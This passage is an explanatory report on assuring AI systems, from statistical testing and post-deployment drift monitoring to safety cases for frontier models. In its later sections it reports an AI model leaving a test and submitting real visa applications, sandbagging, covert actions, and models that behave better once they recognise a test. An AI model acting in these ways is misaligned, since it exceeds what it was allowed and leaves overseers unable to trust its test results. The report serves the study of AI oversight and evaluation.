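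Retraining changes the system, so in principle the count starts again from zero. Waymo combines the miles from many software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. The total is evidence about a series of systems, and applying it to the newest one assumes that the newest is no worse. Waymo could test that assumption for serious-injury crashes. Its human benchmark is 0.21 of these per million miles, so a single release would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it was better than human drivers. Waymo drives millions of miles a week and could reach that figure within weeks if it did not change the software.

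Finally, someone has to decide which trials were failures. This is easy in a simulation, where the position of every pedestrian is already known, but a person or another model has to check recorded driving. Jang had a language model classify crashes from written reports. In 26 of them, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Operators write the reports, and the model's classifications tended to follow their framing.

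A judge that recognised only 7 of every 26 failures would raise the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 111,000. If it always missed a certain kind of failure, no number of trials would be enough. Littlewood and Strigini note that fast computers have made huge simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the judge and the test equipment now matter more than the number of trials.

### Starting with prior evidence

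Jones quotes a message in which Strigini points out that nobody would develop a driverless car without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives a mile. Bayesian inference combines such prior confidence with test results. This normally requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which is hard to defend. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they make only one or two statements about their confidence and assume the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed this kind of reasoning for claims made by experts.

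Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before testing, that a detector fails at most once in 100,000 trials. They want to be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000. The worst case consistent with their statement is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above one in 10,000. The odds that the detector is good enough are then 9 to 1 before testing. After n trials without a failure, they are about

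9 × e^(0.00009n) to 1.

The engineers need odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 8,300 trials instead of the 30,000 required by the 3/p rule. But if they start with only 50% confidence, they need about 32,700. The saving comes entirely from their prior confidence, so they have to justify that confidence with evidence from outside the test. This is hard for a learned component because there is no established way to convert training records into a probability.

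Prior confidence matters even more for extreme reliability targets. Strigini recalls that when he and Littlewood analysed commercial aircraft, they found that flying before certification added almost nothing to the confidence engineers could claim without it.

### Simulating difficult conditions more often

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials needed by concentrating on conditions in which failures are likely. Suppose a low sun is present in one in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. A team could simulate 20,000 encounters, 10,000 of them with a low sun. If the detector fails in 10 of those 10,000, its failure rate in a low sun is about one in 1,000. Multiplying by how often a low sun occurs gives about one low-sun failure per million encounters. With an ordinary random sample, the team would need about 10 million encounters to see 10 such failures.

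The calculation depends on knowing how often the sun is low. If it is actually low in one in 200 encounters, the risk is five times as high as calculated. The simulator also has to reproduce glare accurately.

Failures the team hasn't thought to look for are a more serious problem. It ran 10,000 encounters without a low sun and saw no failures, but this shows only that the failure rate in those conditions is below about three in 10,000. That limit is 300 times the risk from the low sun. Ruling out unknown dangers therefore takes many more tests than measuring a known one with importance sampling.

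### Adding a second system

Engineers can also combine several systems that are unlikely to fail together. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the majority decides the output. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong in about three of every trillion runs. Testers could support the one-in-a-million figures with a few million runs of each version.

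Butler and Finelli doubted that separately written programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed on the same ones far more often than independence would predict. Testing the combined versions for a feasible time may not reveal this problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a given pair fails together once in 10 million hours. That is about 1,000 times as often as independence predicts, but testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see it happen.

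Different sensors can also fail together, like the hospital robot's identity checks. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and half of each sensor's misses happen in heavy rain, which occurs in 1% of encounters. Each sensor then misses 5% of pedestrians in the rain. Even if the sensors' misses are independent in any given weather, both miss the same person about 25 times in a million encounters, instead of the one time expected if rain had no effect. The failures of two networks trained on the same images could be even more closely related, because both networks may lack the same examples.

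Littlewood and Strigini see more promise in pairing a complex system with one simple enough to be free of faults. Suppose a network fails once in 10,000 times, and engineers judge that its monitor has a 1% chance of containing any fault. If their doubts about the two are independent, the probability that both fail on a given occasion is at most one in a million. The warehouse cart's braking rule could qualify as such a monitor, but a second pedestrian detector could not, because nobody expects it to be free of faults.

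### Weighting results by expected use

A reliability model can combine test results from different conditions according to how common each condition is in use. Suppose a detector has passed all its tests so far:

| Condition | Share of use | Tests without a failure | Limit on failure rate | Contribution to overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Dusk | 9% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.009% |
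| Rain at night | 1% | 100 | 3% | 0.03% |
| All conditions | 100% | 33,100 | | 0.048% |

Rain at night is only 1% of use but accounts for more than 60% of the overall limit. Another 900 failure-free tests in those conditions would lower the limit from 0.048% to 0.021%, while another 900 in daylight would barely change it. The team can therefore use the model to decide what to test next.

The total is less certain than its parts because their chances of error can add up. If three limits each hold with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold is only guaranteed to be at least 85%. The shares of use are also estimates, and they change if the maker starts selling the car in a rainier country.

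For a neural network, developers can divide the possible inputs much more finely, into small regions where they expect the network to behave consistently. They estimate the failure rate in each region and weight it by how often real inputs fall there. A formal proof of robustness can cover a whole region. This method, like formal proof, suits networks that take only a few numbers as input. A new camera image will almost never fall into a region that the developers have tested. They can compress each image into a few dozen numbers and divide those up instead, but two images with nearly the same numbers may still differ in the detail that makes the network fail.

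## Keeping assurance valid after deployment

Test results apply only to the system that the team tested, in conditions like those of the test. After release, the system and its conditions can both change, so parts of an assurance case may become false although nobody has edited it. For a pedestrian detector, this can happen in several ways:

| Change | Example | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
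| Inputs drift | Electric scooters become common | The claim that the test images resemble real roads |
| Users change | Drivers come to rely on automatic braking and watch the road less | The argument that an attentive driver will brake if the detector misses someone |
| The maker retrains the network | A new version learns to recognise scooter riders | Every test result for the old version |
| A supplier updates a part | New camera software sharpens the images | The same test results, perhaps without the carmaker's knowledge |
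| The system gets a new use | A forklift maker buys the detector | The operating domain and the hazard analysis |

Changes in users' behavior are easy to overlook. If drivers stop watching the road, the detector's input images and miss rate stay the same, but more of its misses end in collisions.

### A new camera, from analysis to release

Suppose a supplier stops making the detector's camera and the carmaker has to fit another. Parts LA2 and LA3 of MITRE's assurance plan are for managing such a change, but each team has to work out the details.

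The engineers begin with an *impact analysis*, marking everything in the assurance case that depends on the camera. The evidence for the time-to-collision calculation still holds because the calculation uses radar, but the results for missed pedestrians and false detections no longer hold. The engineers also have to mark the safety cage, which rejects images unlike the training data. If the new, sharper camera renders colours differently, the cage might reject every image of a pedestrian, and the car could then fail to brake at all.

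The team next needs to retest with new images, because the old test images came from the old camera. It can mount both cameras on one car so that they record the same people at the same moment. Suppose that each version misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians, including 20 whom the other version detected. The team can then be 95% confident that the miss rate has risen by no more than about 1.0 percentage point. If it had tested each camera on a different 1,000 people, the limit would be about 1.6 points. Before it sees the results, the team should decide how large an increase it would accept. It should also look at the 20 new misses individually, because the average would not show whether, for example, 15 of them were road workers.

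The team then revises the assurance case. It replaces the outdated evidence, records which versions of the camera, network and safety cage the new evidence covers, and reconsiders old defeaters. If the developers once restricted the detector to daylight because it failed at dusk, they have to find out at what light level it fails with the new camera.

After release, some cars have the old camera and some the new one. Two cameras and three versions of the network in use make six combinations, and as part of *configuration control*, the carmaker's update software should block any that the team has not tested. The carmaker can also release the change to a few hundred cars first, which would reveal frequent ghost braking within days but provide hardly any evidence about rare failures.

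### Approving changes in advance

If a regulator had to approve every such change, makers might put off useful improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device maker submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* traces the idea to a 2019 discussion paper. The FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and another version in August 2025.

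According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan describes the permitted modifications, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, with criteria for acceptance, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker of a device like MITRE's hospital robot could propose a plan to the FDA for replacing the device's camera. The plan might limit the change to cameras above a certain resolution and require a paired test of pulse readings on patients with a range of skin tones.

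*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in use. Their product, Fibresolve, examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which is lung scarring with no known cause. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software reverts to version 1 if any of these are unavailable.

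The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients that it correctly rules out). The developers also had to show that neither figure had fallen by as much as 10 percentage points. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% interval |
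|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (217 others) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones.

This shows that a maker can specify a change, test it against a preset limit and keep the old version as a fallback. But the limit was generous, since 10 points is about a quarter of version 1's sensitivity. The test is also weak evidence about drift, because the scans date from 2005 to 2018. Both versions could have become less accurate on the latest scanners, and the comparison would not have detected it. The company ran the study itself, on the same patients it had used to test version 1. If it tests many future versions on them, one may eventually pass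 by luck.

Few makers have such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found them in 28 of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The final guidance appeared only that December, which may explain part of the low figure. However, later research covering 2023 to 2025 also found that most makers of AI devices did not use the plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

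A plan covers only changes the maker foresees. For other changes, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance discusses ways to monitor devices for drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

### Noticing drift

A maker can look for drift by checking each input separately, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*, or by comparing many recent inputs with older ones. SMIRK's safety cage checks each input. In the simulator, it removed about 93% of false detections but wrongly rejected about 3% of nearby pedestrians. A safety cage on a real road would probably do worse.

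NIST's main publication on monitoring after deployment, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes validated monitoring methods as "nascent" and gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any method.

Comparing groups of inputs can reveal gradual changes that no single image would. A carmaker might track 50 measurements daily, such as brightness and the share of images in which the detector reports a pedestrian. If each measurement has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering a false alarm on any given day, the carmaker will get about 18 false alarms a year. Even an alarm that correctly detects a change may not matter. The first snow of winter alters every image but may not make the detector less accurate. A fashion for reflective coats may cause it to miss people, even though the coats change only a few pixels.

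The carmaker needs true labels to find out whether performance has fallen, but Rao and colleagues report that such labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. Nobody on the road records whether each pedestrian was there. The carmaker can pay people to label a random sample of recorded encounters, chosen without regard to what the detector reported. If they reviewed only the images in which it reported a pedestrian, they could count false detections but not missed pedestrians.

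The carmaker also has to choose a threshold for the alarm. Suppose the detector normally misses 5% of pedestrians, the rate rises to 9%, and people label 100 independent encounters each week:

| Misses per 100 that set off the alarm | Average time between false alarms at 5% | Average time to notice the rise to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 16 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 11 or more | 87 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
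| 13 or more | 13 years | 9 weeks |

A low threshold wastes the engineers' time and may lead them to ignore alarms, while a high one leaves a worse detector on the road for longer. Labelling more encounters each week would improve both figures, but it would not help much with a problem that affects only road workers, who might make up one or two of the 100.

### Deciding when to suspend use

Monitoring is useful only if someone is required to act on its alarms. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly. A maker can settle this before release by writing down what triggers a suspension, who can order it, what replaces the system and what must happen before it returns to use. There is less commercial pressure at that stage to keep the system running.

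When to suspend a system depends on what would replace it. If nurses can take over from a hospital robot, suspending it means some lost time. Suspending automatic brakes may lead to deaths, because a detector that misses 20% of people at dusk still finds the other 80%. The carmaker might therefore leave the detector on, warn drivers and work quickly on a repair. Frequent ghost braking, in which the car brakes for obstacles that aren't there, is a better reason to switch the system off at once, because the braking itself creates danger.

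Another option is to return to the previous version. After the camera changed, though, the carmaker could do this only if it had tested the old network with the new camera. If engineers have a proven monitor and a safe fallback, as with the warehouse cart, the system can suspend the network without waiting for a person.

### The gaps NIST reports

Rao and colleagues based their March 2026 report, known as NIST AI 800-4, on three workshops and 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories and list the problems that practitioners and researchers described. It mainly concerns generative AI, but the categories also fit a pedestrian detector:

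| Category | Question for the detector's maker | A problem in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still find pedestrians? | Few reliable labels, and no established baselines or thresholds |
| Operational | Do images reach the network on time? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Do drivers still watch the road? | Little research on how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour |
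| Security | Has anyone tampered with it? | Some AI systems may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it meet current rules in every country of sale? | Complicated rules that keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Are fewer pedestrians getting hurt overall? | Incident records that miss harm spread across many people |

Human factors had the widest range of problems. They came up more in the workshops than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign of neglect. Other problems affect every category. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and each incident database has its own criteria. A carmaker that buys a network may not know what data it was trained on, while the supplier may never learn how it performs on the road. Workshop participants disagreed about basic questions, such as who should monitor a system and how often, or could not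 answer them.

These are opinions that NIST collected and organised. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method, and the number of people who mention a problem is a poor measure of the harm it causes.

NIST's second report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, 2026), covers a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. Its areas for future work show what is still missing, including updated guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, resources to help model developers prepare, better monitoring and evidence collection, and ways to share information. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

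Nelson (2026) explains in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the existing guide, SP 800-61, is for cybersecurity incidents. A team that followed it after a detector failed to detect a road worker might search for an intruder who didn't exist. NIST plans to update its advice on attacks and, as a separate project, write recommendations on misuse and malfunction, according to *AI Incident Management*, its slides from the workshop. The detector's failure would belong in the second project, although that project's emphasis is on national security and public safety.

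### Agents whose tools and tasks keep changing

An AI agent is harder to monitor than a detector because it can choose its own actions, and its owner may give it new tools every week. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went outside the test conditions and used the real form, which it found on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

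That month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for such incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. It advises these organisations to monitor for unexpected activity, check that the monitors work, keep evidence and shut down undesired activity. Before they let the agent resume, they should verify and strengthen the barriers that contain it. For the visa forms, that could mean blocking the agent's access to real government websites and testing the block. Repairing only the practice page would leave the agent free to do the same thing the next time a page failed.

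In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose replacing occasional audits of agents with continuous checks. They borrow the idea of "posture" from cybersecurity, where companies use software to check constantly whether their protections work. In their framework, an organisation breaks each obligation into claims, links each claim to controls and tests those controls automatically. Each test passes or fails, and the software combines the results into a status for the claim, the system and the whole organisation.

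For example, a company might claim that its customer-service agent can issue refunds only with a person's approval. A program could compare the agent's tools with an approved list every minute. If somebody added a tool that sends money directly, the check and the claim that depends on it would fail within a minute, whereas an annual audit might not find the tool until months later.

Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing frameworks and found that these rely on documents and lack the automation that agents need. Their own framework reached Level 4, "posture-ready", on a scale they designed and applied themselves. They also mapped the Australian government's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The mapping shows that people can break official guardrails into claims and connect those claims to evidence from a real product, but it does not measure how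 many failures the checks would catch or how many false alarms they would raise. Continuous assurance across many short-lived agents remains a proposal.

False alarms could be a serious problem at that scale. If a system has 200 independent checks and each fails wrongly 1% of the time, each round has an 87% chance of at least one false failure. The company would have to make the checks far more reliable or allow some failures in the overall status, which could hide a real one. A pass-or-fail result also hides the size of a problem. A detector allowed to miss at most 7% of pedestrians fails whether it misses 8% or 40%.

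Automatic checks also suit some claims better than others. A program can easily confirm that an agent's log is switched on, but not that its refund decisions are fair. Participants in NIST's workshops warned of the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easiest to find. A company that automates only the easy checks could have a dashboard full of passes.

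## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

A program can check a customer-service agent's tools every minute because somebody has listed the tools the agent may have. The company that trained the agent's language model has no such list, because its other customers use the same model to write software, summarise medical notes and help with homework. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as *frontier* models, still have to decide whether each one is safe enough to release, and some researchers want them to justify that decision with a safety case.

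### No fixed use and no complete list of hazards

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines these efforts from a safety engineering perspective, quotes a standard definition in which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". SMIRK had one application, emergency braking, and one environment, a simulated country road. A frontier model has no single application or environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) describes its usual setting as widespread deployment, where many users can interact with it in an open-ended way.

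A team cannot finish a hazard analysis for a model that has no fixed use. SMIRK's two hazards followed from its single job. A model that answers any question has no such short list, and every new product built on it can add hazards after release.

Some users also want to cause harm, so a model's average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one in a million wordings of a forbidden request. Ordinary users would almost never hit on such a wording, but an attacker can have a program try millions of wordings and then share one that works.

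### Assuring the model or the system

Robbins and colleagues at MITRE do not consider it particularly useful, or even feasible, to assure AI "in a general sense". How much a fault matters can depend on what the model is used for. For example, inventing one fact in a hundred is a nuisance when a model drafts slogans but dangerous when it summarises drug allergies.

One reason to assure the model itself is that product teams cannot prevent some of the harms it makes possible. If a model can help a beginner attack a power company, a hospital that uses the model to summarise notes cannot prevent the attack, because the attacker does not need the hospital's product. Only the developer can examine the model's training, switch off its safeguards for a test or delay its release. It would also be wasteful for thousands of customers to test the same model for the same dangerous abilities.

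Most assurance claims depend on where a model is used, as MITRE holds, but some do not. For example, whether clinicians can rely on a model's summaries depends on the hospital, its records and its staff. However, the claim that a model cannot help a beginner attack a power company does not depend on any particular product, so the developer can argue it once for all of them.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) joins the two kinds of claim. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument balances safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy and equity, integrates social and technical evidence, and is grounded in established safety practice. For the hospital's summariser, it would first address whether this use is acceptable at all, then the safety of the whole system, including the clinicians who check the summaries, and finally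 the model. AMLAS can supply the claims about a narrow model. For a frontier model, developers must also deal with hazardous behaviour from its more advanced abilities.

The levels are difficult to connect. The hospital needs to know how often the model omits an allergy from notes like the hospital's, while the developer can offer average benchmark scores and evidence about cyberattacks. Someone still has to test the hospital's claim and repeat the tests whenever the developer replaces the model.

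### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments for a model's safety into four types:

| Type | Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause the harm, even without safeguards | The tests did not bring out its full ability |
| Control | The model cannot cause the harm with its safeguards in place | Someone gets around the safeguards |
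| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but consistently behaves well | It behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers are wrong, perhaps because they share its faults |

They also list 16 smaller arguments that could form part of a case, and rate each on how soon developers could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful models. None gets the top rating on all three.

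Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case based on inability. They break the main claim into "red lines", each a dangerous capability, and developers supply evidence that the model has not crossed any of them. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sufficient even for near-future models.

### The inability argument, step by step

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work the inability argument out in detail for cyberattacks. Four of the seven worked at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. The developer supports it as follows:

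1. *Divide the attacks into conventional and novel ones.* The developer can test for conventional attacks. For novel ones, it shows that it will monitor for new threats, revise the case when they appear and take the model offline quickly in an emergency.
2. *Choose threat models.* Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the model raises a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacks on critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest threat models. If the model cannot help with those, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely to help with harder ones.
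3. *Choose proxy tasks.* These are safe exercises that stand in for the real attack. The solver has to find a hidden string of characters in a practice system, so a computer can mark the result.
4. *Set thresholds.* The developer finds out how well non-experts and apprentices do on the exercises without the model.
5. *Run the evaluation.* People can attempt the exercises with the model's help, or the model can attempt them as an agent.
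6. *Show that the tests brought out the model's full ability.* The developer gives the model good tools, tries many prompts and trains it further on examples.

Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises with only an internet search and 18% with the model, while apprentices solve 40%. The result supports the claim because the model has not raised non-experts to the apprentices' level, even though it has nearly doubled their success rate. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template needs a better treatment of uplift, including attacks that become more frequent without becoming more skilled.

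They list defeaters at most steps. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know to test for them. A hostile state may have better training examples than the evaluators. Monitoring may be too slow to stop a novel attack. A developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a profitable model, and it cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published.

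The sixth step is especially easy to get wrong. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts scores about 5% when it gets one attempt at each exercise, but an attacker who uses it for 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. The developer therefore has to give the model as many attempts at each exercise as an attacker would have the resources to make.

The rule about testing the easiest threats also assumes that models first learn the tasks people find easy. A model that is poor at a beginner's task but good at a specialist's could pass the tests.

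The template does not solve the problem of incomplete hazard lists. "Conventional or novel" covers every possible attack by definition, so the logic is valid. But any unforeseen attack falls under "novel", where the only evidence is a promise to watch and react. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

### How an inability claim expires

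An inability claim can become false when somebody gives the same model better tools, and a developer has to argue it afresh for each successor. AISI's tests in 2026 show how little time that may leave. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results, published on 1 December, were:

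| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 independent runs on this network imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78%. OpenAI could have used Zero Energy as evidence of GPT-5.6 Sol's inability, but the same claim would have been false for the next model. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

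AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to test an inability claim but means the results do not describe what the public can do with the models. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the tests do not prove that either model could break into a company whose staff were watching. But the developer has to justify an inability claim, and these results leave little support for one.

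Easier proxy tasks gave less warning. The security company Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated network attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were only six percentage points apart on these tests, but on Zero Energy one always succeeded and the other never did. Long tasks can magnify small differences. If a job had 50 steps and one mistake ruined it, a model that got each step right 94% of the time would finish in 4.5% of attempts, and one that got each step right 99.9% of the time would finish in 95%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its targets were different from AISI's, so the two findings are compatible, but a safety case that relied on Irregular's finding would have needed revision by December.

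Evaluators may also run out of tasks hard enough to show a model's limits. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone, so it also used other evidence to judge that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks (METR, 2026).

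OpenAI has effectively given up the inability argument for its latest models' cyber abilities. Its "Critical" threshold covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI first said it could not rule out this level for Astra, then rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch. AISI's results support OpenAI's view of both models.

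The argument then has to rest on safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get past its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors high-risk accounts. The refusal rate is a large improvement, but each request that succeeds now reaches a more capable model. Safeguards also have to be switched on. Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

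### Models that recognise a test

Every type of argument in the table uses tests, and a test is misleading if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection *evaluation awareness*. During a test, the model might hide an ability (*sandbagging*) or behave better than usual.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true figure. If it recognises all of them, evaluators will see no misbehaviour, however many tests they run. The statistical bounds for rare failures assume that the trials resemble real use, which is false when the model behaves differently in tests.

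In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Much more capable models have appeared since.

There is experimental evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from users. The rate of covert actions in one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably in a test, and the experiments showed that this belief reduced covert behaviour.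 The researchers therefore could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real environment for a simulation. A 2026 letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, quotes the company's account of one such incident. Mythos 5 worked out that an action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A model that takes more risks in simulations may behave worse in tests than it usually does, but it becomes dangerous whenever it wrongly believes that nothing is at stake.

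Goemans and colleagues suggest training a model further on worked examples, which should usually reveal hidden abilities but can fail if the examples are poor. In 2024 they also thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but a developer would now have to justify that judgement again. To check whether a model behaves differently when tested, evaluators can make tests more realistic and compare the results with samples from actual use. Reading the model's reasoning helps only when the reasoning mentions that the task might be a test.

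### What developers publish

Developers usually publish a *system card* with each new model, describing its abilities, test results and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring of all the model's activity, including its written reasoning, and tests the model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI also reports that the model is more resistant to attempts to get around its restrictions. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. These describe the risks of its models, and its plans for reducing them, in more detail. Its August 2026 report covers three threats, which do not include cyberattacks: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons.

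The reports contain arguments and evidence, so outsiders can review them much as they would a safety case. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared later. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A weak argument is a problem even when its conclusion is true, because the same argument could be used next time to support a false one.

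METR has since reviewed Anthropic's work on quite different terms. The table compares its pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR 2026) with two reviews of the August risk report: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR 2026).

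| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days' access to the model | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment section, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
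| Automated research section, November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |

### The November review

The November review was part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

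METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but disagreed about how close those models were to a warning level. The public report stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

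The difference matters because of Anthropic's policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read its findings as showing that the company had passed the threshold for acceleration. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In its amended S-1 filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

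METR's main benchmark analysis put the rate of progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analysis choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. These results could not prove that the ratio was below two or that it was above two, so the outcome would depend on whether Anthropic or a critic had to supply the proof. A policy with a numerical threshold therefore also needs a rule about who bears the burden of proof.

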